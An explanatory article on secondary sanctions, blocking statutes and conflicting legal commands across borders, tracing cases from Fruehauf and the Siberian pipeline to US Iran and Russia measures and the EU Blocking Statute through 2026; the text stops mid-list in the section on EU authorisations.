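# Secondary sanctions, blocking statutes and contradictory legal commands across borders

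## What happens when one state forbids what another requires

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that a government uses to try to change the conduct of another government, or of particular people and companies. Most bind only the citizens and businesses of the state that issues them. Since the middle of the twentieth century, the United States has also applied some of its sanctions to foreigners abroad, and several of its trading partners have responded with laws that forbid their own companies to comply. A company subject to both can break American law by selling to a customer and break its home law by refusing to sell.

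Most differences between two legal systems still let a company comply with both. If American law forbids a sale and French law merely allows it, a French company can satisfy both by not selling. It cannot satisfy both if French law requires the sale, whether because the company has signed a contract, a court has ordered delivery, or a statute forbids the company to refuse because of the American ban.

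### On what grounds a state regulates conduct

Under international law, a state should have some connection with the conduct it regulates, and two kinds of connection are undisputed. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens inside its borders. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are.

A third ground is the effect of foreign conduct at home. *Building Resilience Against Secondary Sanctions in an Increasingly Polarized World* (Mas Palacios, 2021) traces this "effects doctrine" to the *Lotus* case of the 1920s, in which an international court allowed Turkey to try a French officer whose ship had sunk a Turkish vessel on the high seas. An American court applied the doctrine broadly in 1945, holding that a state may impose liability on foreigners for acts abroad that have consequences within its borders. How direct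 and serious the consequences must be is still disputed.

Control of a currency or a market is closer to leverage than to a legal ground. American sanctions can attach to dollars that a foreigner holds abroad and to American goods that he resells. A state with a large enough market can also threaten to shut a foreigner out of it without claiming any authority over him. A defender of the practice can say this is not a command, because every government chooses whom it trades with and the threat only sets a condition of entry, which the foreigner may decline. Mas Palacios objects that such measures presuppose a foreigner whose own government has chosen neutrality or another policy, and that overriding that choice conflicts with the sovereign equality of states. The defender's point has some force for a firm with few American customers, but much less for a bank that cannot operate without dollars.

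A command is extraterritorial when it governs conduct outside the territory of the state that gives it. Such a command can be lawful, and few governments object when a state forbids its own citizens to bribe officials abroad. They start to object when a state also regulates what foreigners do abroad.

Three terms follow from this.

- **Primary sanctions** are prohibitions that a state imposes on its own nationals and companies, and on conduct with a link to its territory, currency or goods. Example: American law forbids a manufacturer in Detroit to sell trailers to a country under embargo.
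- **Secondary sanctions** are penalties, such as loss of market or banking access, that a state threatens against foreigners whose dealings with a sanctioned target need have no link to that state. Example: a French oil company invests French money in an Iranian field, and Washington cuts it off from American banks.
- **A blocking statute** is a law that forbids people under a state's jurisdiction to comply with specified foreign laws. Example: a European regulation forbids the same oil company to abandon the Iranian field in obedience to Washington. (American lawyers also say "blocking" for the freezing of assets, which is unrelated.)

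### Fruehauf: a French court takes over the company

The United States imposed an embargo on China in December 1950, after Chinese forces entered the Korean War. Its main allies restricted strategic goods but kept trading in other goods. To stop American firms from selling through foreign subsidiaries, the US Treasury applied the embargo to any company, wherever organised, that Americans "owned or controlled".

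The Treasury seldom confronted those subsidiaries directly. *The Trading with the Enemy Act and the Controlled Canadian Corporation*, a 1968 paper by the American lawyer Corcoran, describes how officials instead warned the American shareholders, whom American courts could easily reach and who in theory faced up to ten years in prison. Bad publicity and the possible loss of government contracts added to the pressure. In 1958 the Aluminium Company of Canada turned down a Chinese order worth a million dollars during a recession, and no judge ever considered whether American law applied to it. Such compliance leaves almost no trace, and Corcoran found that Canadian ministers seemed not to have known of the rule during its first seven years.

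*Fruehauf* reached a court because Fruehauf-France, the subsidiary, had French minority shareholders. The Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned two thirds of the company, which made truck trailers, and French investors owned the rest. Fruehauf-France had agreed to supply 60 trailers to Berliet, a French truck maker that planned to export them to China. When the American authorities began to investigate, the Fruehauf group told Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from it and threatened to sue.

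Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a case summary for law students, shows why the French side was alarmed. Berliet accounted for 40 percent of the subsidiary's exports, cancellation would have exposed the subsidiary to damages of more than five million francs, and over 600 French employees stood to lose their jobs if the subsidiary collapsed. The French directors, including the company's president, Raoul Massardy, went to the commercial court. The American directors replied that no court had jurisdiction to run a company in the interest of its minority.

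The court appointed a receiver and told him to complete the contract. The Americans appealed, and in May 1965 the Paris court of appeal upheld the appointment. It reasoned from company law that a judge who appoints a temporary administrator must put the company's interests above the personal interests of particular shareholders, even majority shareholders. The judges also gave weight to public policy, including employment. Appointing the receiver removed the Americans' control over whether to complete the contract, so the judges did not need to declare the American embargo unlawful.

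Corcoran found no sign that the US government tried to prosecute the parent or its officers, although the subsidiary had clearly carried out a forbidden transaction. He thought Canadian minority shareholders might use the same device, but that it would rarely work, because small shareholders may never hear of a particular export order and a parent can keep foreign orders from reaching the subsidiary at all. One Canadian manufacturer already sent all its export business through its parent's office in Milwaukee.

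### Britain writes the refusal into a statute

Companies could not count on having a director like Massardy, so some legislatures passed laws that contradicted foreign orders, at first in disputes over American antitrust law, which regulates cartels and monopolies. In 1947, after an American grand jury had demanded documents from more than fifty Canadian companies, Ontario passed a law against removing business records from the province. Britain went much further. *The Protection of Trading Interests Bill* (Owles, 1980) reports that the Trade Secretary, John Nott, told the House of Commons that the bill was meant to reinforce the country's defences against states that enforced their economic policies unilaterally in international trade.

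The UK's *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980* lets the Secretary of State counter foreign measures that regulate international trade. He must first conclude that a measure damages, or threatens to damage, British trading interests by controlling what people who do business in Britain do outside the foreign state's territory. He may then require those people to report any demand the foreign state makes of them, and may forbid them to comply. Anyone who knowingly disobeys can be fined but not imprisoned, and in England, Wales and Northern Ireland no prosecution can start without the Secretary of State or the Attorney General. Similar powers cover foreign demands for commercial documents.

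The offence relies only on the two undisputed grounds of jurisdiction, territory and nationality. A person who is neither a British citizen nor a British company commits no offence by ignoring, while outside the United Kingdom, a minister's ban on complying with a foreign command.

American antitrust law lets a successful plaintiff collect three times the loss, and the Act also bars British courts from enforcing such a judgment. A British defendant who has paid can sue in Britain to recover the part that exceeds compensation. Suppose an American court finds a loss of $10 million, triples it to $30 million, and the defendant has so far paid $15 million. One third of the award was compensation, so the plaintiff keeps one third of the payment, $5 million, and the defendant may reclaim $10 million. The defendant cannot recover anything if it had its principal place of business in the foreign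 country, or if the case concerned activities carried on only there.

Apart from this last remedy, the Act adds a penalty for obeying the foreign law without reducing the penalty for disobeying it. A British exporter that follows a minister's direction avoids a British fine but still has whatever exposure it had in the United States. Legislators elsewhere have since run into the same difficulty. Global Sanctions, a reference site, lists the Act as Britain's current blocking statute.

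### The Siberian pipeline and the Dutch geophones

On 13 December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible, and on 29 December he barred American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After the energy crisis of the 1970s, the European allies wanted the gas, and they thought a milder response would be wiser.

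On 22 June 1982 the United States extended the ban to companies abroad. A foreign company now needed American permission to ship oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union if Americans owned or controlled the company, if the equipment contained American parts, or, in many cases, if the equipment derived from American technical data. The rules also applied to contracts already signed.

The European Communities, in their *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), tested these rules against each possible ground of jurisdiction:

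- *Territory* could not support them, because the conduct took place in Europe.
- *Nationality* failed too. The International Court of Justice had determined a company's nationality in 1970 mainly by its place of incorporation and registered office, and these were European. Goods and technology, the Communities added, have no nationality.
- *Protection of national security*, a disputed ground in any case, was not available, since Washington had issued the rules under its foreign policy powers and had left its separate national security powers unused.
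- *Effects* would require direct, foreseeable and substantial consequences in the United States, and the Communities could see none in a European sale to Siberia.

The *Comments* also used American law to argue against Washington. Congress had passed laws to keep American companies out of other countries' boycotts, and so had objected to what Washington was now doing to Europeans. Under American legal doctrine, states with conflicting commands were also supposed to consider moderating enforcement, and one relevant factor was the hardship to the person subject to both.

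Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, agreed to sell the French company Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground. The delivery terms named the USSR. Some weeks later, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, Sensor announced that it could not deliver because, as the subsidiary of an American corporation, it had to respect the June embargo. The buyer sued in The Hague.

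On 17 September 1982 the court ordered Sensor to deliver. Dutch law governed the contract, so the American embargo could excuse Sensor only if a Dutch judge had reason to give it effect. The published case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists the grounds the court examined, which are largely those of the European protest: nationality, the protective principle and effects. The court rejected them all because Sensor was a Dutch company whoever held its shares, a foreign policy interest did not amount to a threat to American security, and the sale had no direct and illicit effect on American soil. By holding that the embargo exceeded what international law allows, the Dutch court went further than the Paris judges in *Fruehauf*, who had worked around the American rule.

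Neither judgment could bind an American official, and most companies in the pipeline dispute had no court judgment. Some had begun to comply with Washington, Mas Palacios writes, when European governments threatened them with civil and criminal penalties for breaking their pipeline contracts. France spoke of requisitioning factories. The companies then delivered, and the United States barred them from American trade.

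Companies that had obeyed their home governments suffered the consequences until Washington made a political retreat. Reagan lifted the sanctions in mid-November 1982 and credited an agreement with the allies on trade with the Soviet Union. The French foreign minister, Claude Cheysson, denied that the two were connected.

### The laws of 1996

Mas Palacios counts the pipeline ban among the earliest secondary sanctions. It is a borderline case under the definition above, because each of its rules depended on an American owner, component or licence. In 1996 Congress passed two laws that required much less of a connection to the United States.

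The first concerned Cuba, under American embargo since the early 1960s. The embargo had originally largely exempted foreign subsidiaries, in good part, Corcoran thought, because of Canadian complaints about the China rules. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996, by contrast, exposed foreigners to lawsuits in American courts if they "trafficked" in property that the Cuban government had confiscated from Americans. It also barred such people from entering the United States. The confiscated property still provided an American link of some kind. The Iran-Libya Sanctions Act, which Congress justified by the two countries' support for terrorism and pursuit of weapons of mass destruction, required no such link. It directed the president to penalise any person, of any nationality, who made certain investments in Iranian or Libyan oil.

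The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization, and on 22 November 1996 it adopted the EU Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the American laws it lists. The two sides reached a truce in 1997 and 1998, in which the United States granted suspensions and waivers and the EU halted its trade complaint. The truce lasted until 2018, when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and brought its sanctions back. China has since adopted its own blocking rules and issued its first order under them in May 2026.

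In 1965 a company had to wait for a judge to order delivery. A blocking statute puts the contrary command in force before any customer places an order, so a manager can know in advance that refusing the sale will break one law and making it will bring punishment under another. What should someone who wants to obey the law do when every available act is illegal somewhere?

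## How US secondary sanctions reach people outside the United States

Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners with penalties for dealings that American law does not forbid. A French oil company that loses its American bank accounts over an investment in Iran, for example, has usually broken no American law. Other American rules do prohibit foreigners from some dealings with sanctioned countries, on different grounds, but people often call both kinds of rule "secondary sanctions". A company trying to obey two governments needs to tell them apart, because it can lawfully go ahead with a deal only if it faces a threat rather than a prohibition, and even then the consequences might ruin it.

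### From an executive order to a closed account

A refinery in eastern China that buys Iranian crude can face US sanctions even if the ship and the currency are also foreign. A US statute or executive order will already have named that kind of conduct. Executive Order 13902 of January 2020 exposed anyone who operated in Iran's construction, mining, manufacturing or textile sectors to sanctions. It also let the Treasury add other sectors, and the Treasury added petroleum and petrochemicals in October 2024.

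The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers most US sanctions, then decides that this refinery fits the description and places it on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. The designation freezes whatever the refinery owns in the United States and forbids US persons to deal with it. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. OFAC needs no conviction and holds no hearing beforehand, though the refinery can later ask to come off the list or sue in an American court. Asia Times explains that OFAC's "50% rule" applies the same restrictions to any entity in which sanctioned parties together own half or more, even if that entity is not itself listed.

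Foreigners come under pressure at the next step. If a Chinese bank handles the refinery's payments, OFAC may designate the bank as well, or the Treasury may act against its correspondent accounts, which a foreign bank keeps at American banks to send and receive dollars. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), section 2 of the order lets the Treasury bar or restrict these accounts if the foreign bank knowingly facilitates a significant transaction for a person blocked under the order, or one involving significant goods or services for a covered Iranian sector. The resulting command to close the account binds the American bank, not the Chinese one.

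In July 2012, the Treasury cut China's Bank of Kunlun off from the American financial system for providing services to Iranian banks. Kunlun is now on a separate list for restricted correspondent accounts, which blocks that access without freezing a bank's assets. According to Chinese media cited by Asia Times, it has continued to settle Iranian and Russian oil trade through China's own payment system by offsetting one shipment of goods against another. A bank that does most of its business in dollars could not operate this way.

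Most foreign firms are never penalized, because they avoid the target. Treasury regulations list factors that make a transaction "significant", including its size and frequency, what the bank's managers knew and whether they hid anything, but set no threshold. "Knowingly" also covers what a bank should have known. An insurer or shipping line that earns little from one refinery therefore has good reason to turn it away, along with other customers that look similar. Refusing more business than a sanctions law requires is called overcompliance.

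OFAC can encourage this without designating anyone. Steptoe reports that on 4 November 2026 OFAC added the words "Secondary sanctions risk" and a reference to section 2 to more than 1,000 existing entries on the SDN list. Nobody's legal position changed, but screening software may now show the warning whenever a payment matches one of those names. A clerk in Singapore who sees it will have to justify approving the payment to a superior, but will rarely have to justify refusing it.

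### Four routes into American law

American sanctions law reaches foreigners by four main routes.

| Route | Link to the United States | Does American law forbid the foreigner's act? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary sanctions | None needed | No, it only threatens a consequence | Designation, or loss of US correspondent accounts |
| Ban on American-owned subsidiaries | A US person owns or controls the company | Yes | A civil penalty on the American parent |
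| Causing a US person's violation | An American bank, supplier or other US person takes part | Yes | Civil or criminal penalties on the foreigner |
| Suits under Title III of the Helms-Burton Act | Cuba confiscated the property from a US national | The government imposes no ban, but the act is a civil wrong | Damages, often tripled |

Congress and successive presidents built up the secondary sanctions on Iran in stages. The 1996 law on Iran and Libya, now called the Iran Sanctions Act, targeted oil investors. In 2010 the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA) threatened the correspondent accounts of foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Iran's Revolutionary Guards or for designated Iranian banks. Congress also wanted the older law enforced. *Enactment of Comprehensive Iran Sanctions Act Expands Extraterritorial Reach*, a client note from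 the law firm Akin Gump, points out that the 2010 Act stressed the duty to investigate suspected investors and narrowed the president's general power to waive sanctions, but still allowed waivers for individual companies from "closely cooperating countries".

The Iran Freedom and Counter-Proliferation Act of 2012 (IFCA) extended the threat of secondary sanctions to people who support Iran's energy, shipping and shipbuilding sectors or its ports. Executive Order 13846 of August 2018 covers significant purchases of Iranian oil, among many other things. Greenberg Traurig's *US announces tariff framework targeting countries that acquire goods or services* describes these measures as running in parallel with the embargo on US persons.

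Under secondary sanctions, a foreign company that trades with Iran risks losing access to the American market, but American prosecutors cannot charge it merely for that trade if the trade has no American link. A company willing to take that risk may therefore keep its Iranian customer without committing an offence. In contract disputes, English judges have had to decide whether such a threat counts as a binding law.

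Under US law, foreign subsidiaries of American companies may not knowingly do business with Iran that would be illegal for a US person. Congress required this prohibition in 2012, and OFAC put it into section 560.215 of its Iran regulations. It covers any company outside the United States that a US person owns, by holding at least half the shares by vote or value, or controls, through a board majority or power over the company's decisions. The rule resembles the one the Treasury applied to Fruehauf-France in the 1960s, and officials still work through the American parent, which is liable for the civil penalty if the subsidiary violates the rule. The Cuban embargo contains a similar rule.

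Foreign companies with no American owner can still break American law by drawing a US person into a transaction. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most current sanctions, makes it unlawful to "cause a violation", and foreign companies do this mainly through payments in dollars. When a bank in Paris sends dollars to a bank in Dubai, the two usually settle through accounts in New York. If the payment is for a sanctioned customer, the New York bank performs a service that American law forbids, and the Paris bank has caused the violation. OFAC can impose a civil penalty even if nobody meant to break the law, but a criminal conviction requires wilfulness.

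The best-known example is BNP Paribas, the largest French bank. On 30 June 2014 it agreed to plead guilty in New York to conspiring to violate American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Between 2004 and 2012 it had moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned customers, most of it for Sudanese customers. Employees had removed the customers' names from payment messages and routed Sudanese payments through other banks to disguise their origin. BNP Paribas agreed to pay about $8.97 billion. Nearly all of that was forfeiture equal to the full value of the payments, far more than the bank's profit on them. New York's banking regulator also barred parts of the bank from clearing dollars for a year.

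French officials protested that the penalty was out of proportion, and many of the transactions had been legal in Europe. Critics of the method add that a payment may be in New York for only a moment and need not concern anyone there. But an American bank processed each payment on American soil, which gave Washington a territorial claim it lacked in the Siberian pipeline dispute. BNP Paribas is also a poor example of a bank caught unawares, because it concealed the transactions. CSE Global, a Singapore engineering group, was a more ordinary target. It agreed in 2017 to pay OFAC about $12 million because its subsidiary had used a dollar account at a Singapore bank to pay suppliers on Iranian projects.

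Title III of the Helms-Burton Act lets private plaintiffs sue those who knowingly "traffic" in confiscated property, which includes using or profiting from it as well as buying it. A Spanish hotel company with a resort on confiscated land could owe the value of the claim, and in many cases three times that. Every president suspended the right to sue until Donald Trump let it take effect on 2 May 2019. A later suspension would not stop suits already under way, so a government that settles its dispute with Washington cannot be sure of ending them. The plaintiff also needs an American court with jurisdiction over the defendant, so a foreign company with no business in the United States may be out of reach.

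The United States now also has secondary sanctions in the strict sense on Cuba. Executive Order 14404 lets the US government sanction foreigners who operate in named sectors of the Cuban economy. According to Steptoe, on 5 November 2026 OFAC added electronics, manufacturing, marine and technology to a list that already included energy, mining and finance. The hotel company's lawyers would have to check whether its sector is on the list, in addition to checking its land.

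One sale can fall under several of these rules. If the German subsidiary of an Ohio manufacturer sells pumps to an Iranian refinery and takes payment in dollars, it breaks the ban on American-owned companies, causes a New York bank to break the embargo, and exposes itself to secondary sanctions. Taking payment in euros through European banks would keep the New York bank out of the transaction. If the Ohio parent then sold its German business to a German family, the subsidiary ban would no longer apply. Selling the pumps would then be lawful under American sanctions, provided they contained no controlled American parts or technology, but OFAC could still designate the company for doing so.

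### What the Iran deal lifted, and what came back

These rules did not all change together when American policy on Iran changed. In the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. When the relief took effect on 16 January 2016, the United States lifted most of its nuclear-related secondary sanctions and removed several hundred names from its sanctions lists. It also issued a licence (OFAC's term for permission to do what sanctions would otherwise forbid) that let American-owned subsidiaries trade with Iran.

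The embargo on US persons remained, including the ban on clearing Iranian payments through New York. A European bank could now finance an Iranian airport in euros without fear of secondary sanctions, but one misrouted dollar payment could still lead to a US prosecution. The BNP Paribas penalty was less than two years old, and many large European banks avoided Iranian business.

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. Companies had 90 or 180 days, depending on the sector, to wind down their business with Iran, and OFAC withdrew the licence for subsidiaries. The secondary sanctions on oil returned on 5 November 2018, though eight buyers, including China and India, had temporary exceptions until May 2019. A European manufacturer that had signed a five-year contract with an Iranian customer in 2017, relying on the deal, therefore became exposed to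 sanctions in the contract's second year, although neither European law nor the customer had changed.

The other parties stayed in the deal. In September 2025 the United Nations sanctions lifted under the deal also returned, in what is known as the snapback. By then, the American threat against foreign buyers had been back in force for almost seven years.

### The Chinese refineries

By 2025 most of Iran's oil exports went to China, largely to independent refineries that the trade calls "teapots". OFAC designated five refining companies in thirteen months:

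- Shandong Shouguang Luqing Petrochemical, on 20 March 2025
- Shandong Shengxing Chemical, on 16 April 2025
- Hebei Xinhai Chemical Group, on 8 May 2025
- Shandong Jincheng Petrochemical Group, on 9 October 2025
- Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian) Refinery, on 24 April 2026

OFAC relied on Executive Orders 13902 and 13846. CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026) describes the alleged conduct as the purchase of Iranian petroleum, a transaction between two foreign parties. OFAC called Hengli one of Tehran's most valued customers, and on the day it listed the company, it also sanctioned about 40 shipping companies and vessels.

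The Treasury meanwhile put pressure on the refineries' banks. On 15 April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that two Chinese banks, which he did not name, had received letters threatening secondary sanctions if they supported Iranian transactions. On 28 April OFAC published an alert on the teapot refineries. In it OFAC put China's share of Iran's petroleum exports at about 90 percent, CTILS reports, and called for closer checks on oil transactions involving Chinese refineries, especially those in Shandong province. OFAC also said it was "prepared to deploy secondary sanctions against foreign financial institutions" that continued to support Iran.

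An alert creates no new offence, but a bank that pays for a Shandong refinery's crude after such a warning will struggle to claim that it could not have known where the oil came from. Judging by the 90 percent figure, the earlier designations had achieved little. OFAC had listed four of the refineries by October 2025, and half a year later China was still taking nearly all of Iran's exports. A refinery that sells its fuel at home and pays in renminbi can survive without American banks, but its bank, its insurer and the tanker's owner may find that much harder.

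China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 2 May with an order forbidding compliance with the five designations. In late June 2026, CTILS still described all five companies as listed. A designation has no expiry date, so they will have remained on the list into December unless OFAC removed them. The removals that Steptoe reported for 21 October concerned Belarus and North Korea. OFAC can amend the list on any day, so a trader can rely only on a search made on the day of the transaction.

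### Operation Economic Outcast

The United States was by then at war with Iran. After months of air strikes and a blockade of Iranian ports, Bessent announced a new campaign called Operation Economic Outcast on 24 August 2026. China Daily's *US threatens secondary sanctions on companies doing business with Iran* (2026) lists the five sectors the Treasury singled out: digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. Anyone operating in these sectors of the Iranian economy could face sanctions, wherever they were. The Treasury added that any entity helping Iran launder money or evade sanctions risked losing access to the American financial system.

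The designations that followed reached well beyond buyers of Iranian oil, to firms that sold ordinary services to customers OFAC objected to. On 21 October OFAC listed Karnakis and Karnakis, a law firm with offices in Panama and Greece, which it accused of setting up and managing companies for operators of the "shadow fleet", the tankers that covertly carry sanctioned oil. On 4 November it listed an Indian network that had allegedly supplied false flags and certificates to such ships, and a Turkish company that provided ground services to sanctioned airlines. Two days later it added eight Canadian money services businesses that it alleged had exchanged Iranian rials and other currencies for digital assets.

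A designation takes effect at once, which can leave a crew without insurance or a cargo stranded at sea. OFAC therefore issued two licences with the October listings, valid until 20 November. One allowed people to wind up their dealings with the law firm. The other covered a listed shipping company and its vessels, and permitted emergency repairs, crewing and the unloading of non-Iranian cargo that was on board by 21 October. Foreigners can usually rely on such licences too, because OFAC does not normally sanction them for doing what it has licensed Americans to do.

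### Secondary tariffs

On 18 September 2026, President Trump signed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act. It extends the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996, which was due to lapse in December, by five years to 2031 (Ruthven, 2026, *Trump signs Lindsey Graham Russia-Iran sanctions bill into law*).

For Russia, the U.S. Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026) relies partly on familiar secondary sanctions. As introduced in July, the bill directed the president to sanction foreign banks that engage in significant transactions with Sberbank, VTB or Gazprombank, subject to exceptions. It also targeted the owners of foreign ports that admit certain sanctioned ships, and foreigners who knowingly supply Russia's defence industry. Its list of goods for that industry ranged from machine tools to lubricant additives. The bill defined "knowingly" to include what a person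 should have known.

Section 113 of the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act contains a new measure, a tariff on whole countries. It directs the president to impose a duty of up to 100 percent on all goods from certain countries that trade in Russian energy, on top of any other duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026), which analyzes the text the Senate passed in August, calls these tariffs "secondary" to distinguish them from the duty of up to 500 percent on goods from Russia itself.

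A country can qualify in two ways:

- It was among the five largest importers of Russian crude oil or natural gas, by volume, in the twelve months before the Act became law, and it knowingly made new purchases 30 days or more after that date. Gas imports do not count if they came to less than 15 percent of Russia's gas exports and the country has taken "significant steps" to reduce them.
- It was among the top five countries that helped to evade sanctions on Russian oil in the same twelve months.

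Buyers of Iranian oil do not face the same duty, although the Act's title suggests they do. Section 113 limits duties to goods from Russia and from countries described only by their part in the Russian trade. China could incur the tariff for buying Russian crude, but not for the Iranian cargoes that led OFAC to designate the five refineries.

It is unclear whose purchases the Act counts as a country's. The clause on evasion expressly covers private persons but the clause on purchases does not, so the Congressional Research Service thinks a court might limit the purchases clause to buying by governments. On that reading, a private refinery could import any amount of Russian crude without exposing its country. It is also unclear whether the European Union could be a "country", since its 27 members far exceed the limit of five. The Act gives no measure for ranking the countries that help evasion,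 and American courts seldom review a choice that Congress has left to the president.

A tariff also affects different people from the sanctions described so far. If Turkey were on the list, an American shop that imported a Turkish chair for $100 might have to pay another $100 at customs, even if the chair maker in Bursa had never bought Russian oil. American law would not forbid the chair maker from doing anything, so it could not remove the duty by changing its own conduct. It could only press its government, or the oil importers, to stop buying Russian oil.

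Two earlier tariff measures relied on the president's emergency powers. From August 2025 until February 2026, the United States charged an extra 25 percent on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). An order signed on 6 February 2026 provided for tariffs on any country that bought goods or services from Iran, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Sets Process for Iran Tariffs But Does Not Apply Them* (2026) reported that none took effect at the time. Two weeks later, another order ended a group of emergency tariffs. The Cuban broadcaster CMHW's *Trump firma revocación de determinados aranceles* lists the Iranian measure among them, but this is weak evidence, and the text of the order could settle the point.

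Under the September Act, the president had until 18 October to impose the duties. On 16 October he signed an order that set the Russian tariff at 500 percent and the secondary tariffs at 100 percent, but also suspended them all. Diaz, in *Trump waives Russia energy tariffs and sanctions under Graham law*, explains that the tariffs conflicted with the president's plan to lower American fuel prices before the November elections by bringing Russian diesel onto the world market. The suspension also avoided a clash with China, India and Turkey, the leading buyers of Russian energy. China's Ministry of Commerce had objected to the law the day after it was signed.

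The order also waived many of the Act's new sanctions, including the regular review of ships that might belong to the shadow fleet. Sanctions that predate the Act continue. According to PortNews' *Trump waives new US Russia sanctions, delaying shadow-fleet vessel review*, the waivers last until the president or the secretary of state decides further action is needed. A company in one of the listed countries could therefore face the full tariff without a new vote in Congress.

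## What the EU Blocking Statute forbids, permits and compensates

The EU Blocking Statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran. It lets them recover losses caused by those laws, and it allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to let a company obey the laws if disobeying them would seriously harm it. The consolidated text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (2018), has thirteen articles and an annex listing the foreign laws. The statute applies directly in every member state, though each state sets its own fines.

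### Whom the statute binds

Under Article 11, the statute binds companies incorporated in the EU, EU citizens who live there and most other residents. It also binds individuals from elsewhere while they work on EU territory. The European Commission's *Guidance Note* (2018) adds that EU citizens established abroad must observe it, even in the United States.

The statute binds companies incorporated in the EU, whoever owns them. The German subsidiary of an Ohio manufacturer is therefore an "EU operator", the Commission's term for anyone the statute binds. The Frankfurt branch of a New York bank is not, because a branch is legally part of the bank. Article 11 may still bind the branch's German employees as individuals. A German company's subsidiary in Ohio also falls outside the statute, but the German parent may not use it to comply with the blocked sanctions.

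EU law therefore forbids the German subsidiary from obeying the American ban on its Iranian business, which puts the subsidiary in much the same position as Fruehauf-France in 1965.

### Which foreign laws count

The statute covers only the laws listed in its Annex and the rules and decisions that derive from them. A Dutch bank that drops a Russian customer for fear of American secondary sanctions does not breach the statute, because the Annex lists no American law on Russia.

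In 1996 the Annex covered American measures on Cuba and the Iran-Libya Sanctions Act. After President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, the Commission adopted an update to the Annex on 6 June. L24's *Updated Blocking Statute in support of Iran nuclear deal enters into force* (2018) reports that the European Parliament and the Council had two months to object. Neither did, and the update took effect on 7 August, the day the first American sanctions returned. It also applied to contracts already signed.

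The Annex now lists five American instruments on Iran:

- The **Iran Sanctions Act of 1996** penalises large investments in Iranian oil, and support for the country's refining and petrochemical industries.
- The **Iran Freedom and Counter-Proliferation Act of 2012** (IFCA) covers energy, shipping, shipbuilding, ports and metals, and support for any Iranian on OFAC's SDN list.
- The **National Defense Authorization Act for 2012** targets foreign banks that deal with Iran's central bank.
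- The **Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012** covers certain insurance and financial messaging services. It also contains the ban on Iranian business by American-owned subsidiaries.
- The **Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations** restrict, among other things, the re-export of American goods to Iran.

The Annex does not list Executive Order 13902, which exposes foreigners active in Iranian textiles and several other sectors to sanctions. President Trump issued the order a year and a half after the Annex was updated. The statute could still cover it if it derived from a listed law, but the order's text does not support that. *Imposing Sanctions With Respect to Additional Sectors of Iran* (Federal Register, 2020) relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and other general laws that the Annex does not list. By contrast, Executive Order 13846 of August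 2018 cites several of the listed Iran acts as legal authority.

The statute probably does not cover Executive Order 13902 itself. Suppose a French company sells looms to an Iranian textile mill. None of the listed laws, as the Annex summarises them, targets textiles, so the company could stop selling to avoid sanctions under the order without breaching the statute. That may change if OFAC then designates the mill, because the Annex includes IFCA, which penalises support for Iranians on the SDN list. Neither the EU courts nor the Commission appears to have settled the point. Executive Order 14404, the recent American order on Cuba, also postdates the last amendment and raises a similar question.

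### When leaving a market counts as compliance

Article 5 forbids EU operators to comply with any requirement or prohibition that results, directly or indirectly, from a listed law. The ban also covers compliance through a subsidiary or other intermediary, and it applies whether the operator complies "actively" or "by deliberate omission". An operator complies actively if it cancels an Iranian contract because of American law, and by deliberate omission if it leaves an Iranian customer's order unanswered for the same reason.

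The statute does not require anyone to trade with Iran or Cuba. According to the European Commission, companies may start, continue or stop business there based on their own assessment of the economic situation, and the statute exists to protect that freedom. A machine maker may therefore leave Iran because its customers pay late, but not because the US government has told it to, though outsiders may be unable to tell which reason led it to leave.

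It is hard to distinguish a business decision from compliance with American sanctions when the threat of those sanctions affects profits. A company that earns €2 million a year in Iran and €200 million in the United States could decide to leave Iran for commercial reasons alone. If that counts as a business decision, the ban on compliance forbids very little, but if it doesn't, companies lose some of the freedom that the Commission promised them. The guidance leaves the question open, and European judges have since had to decide when a company that cuts off a customer must explain why.

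The guidance is stricter on American licences. An EU operator may not ask OFAC for an individual licence to continue its Iranian business without first getting permission from the European Commission, because the request would recognise American jurisdiction over it. It may still talk to American officials to find out what a law means and how much it could harm the company.

### How a company gets permission to obey

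The second paragraph of Article 5 lets the Commission authorise a company to comply with a listed law, fully or in part, if disobeying it would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. The European Commission's *Template for Applications for Authorisations* (2018) states that authorisation is an exception and that no applicant has an individual right to it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/1101* (2018) sets out the procedure. The applicant identifies the exact American provision, describes what it wants to do and supplies evidence of the damage it would otherwise suffer. The Commission then weighs fourteen criteria, none of which the applicant must necessarily meet. The last is "any other relevant factor", and the others fall roughly into four groups:

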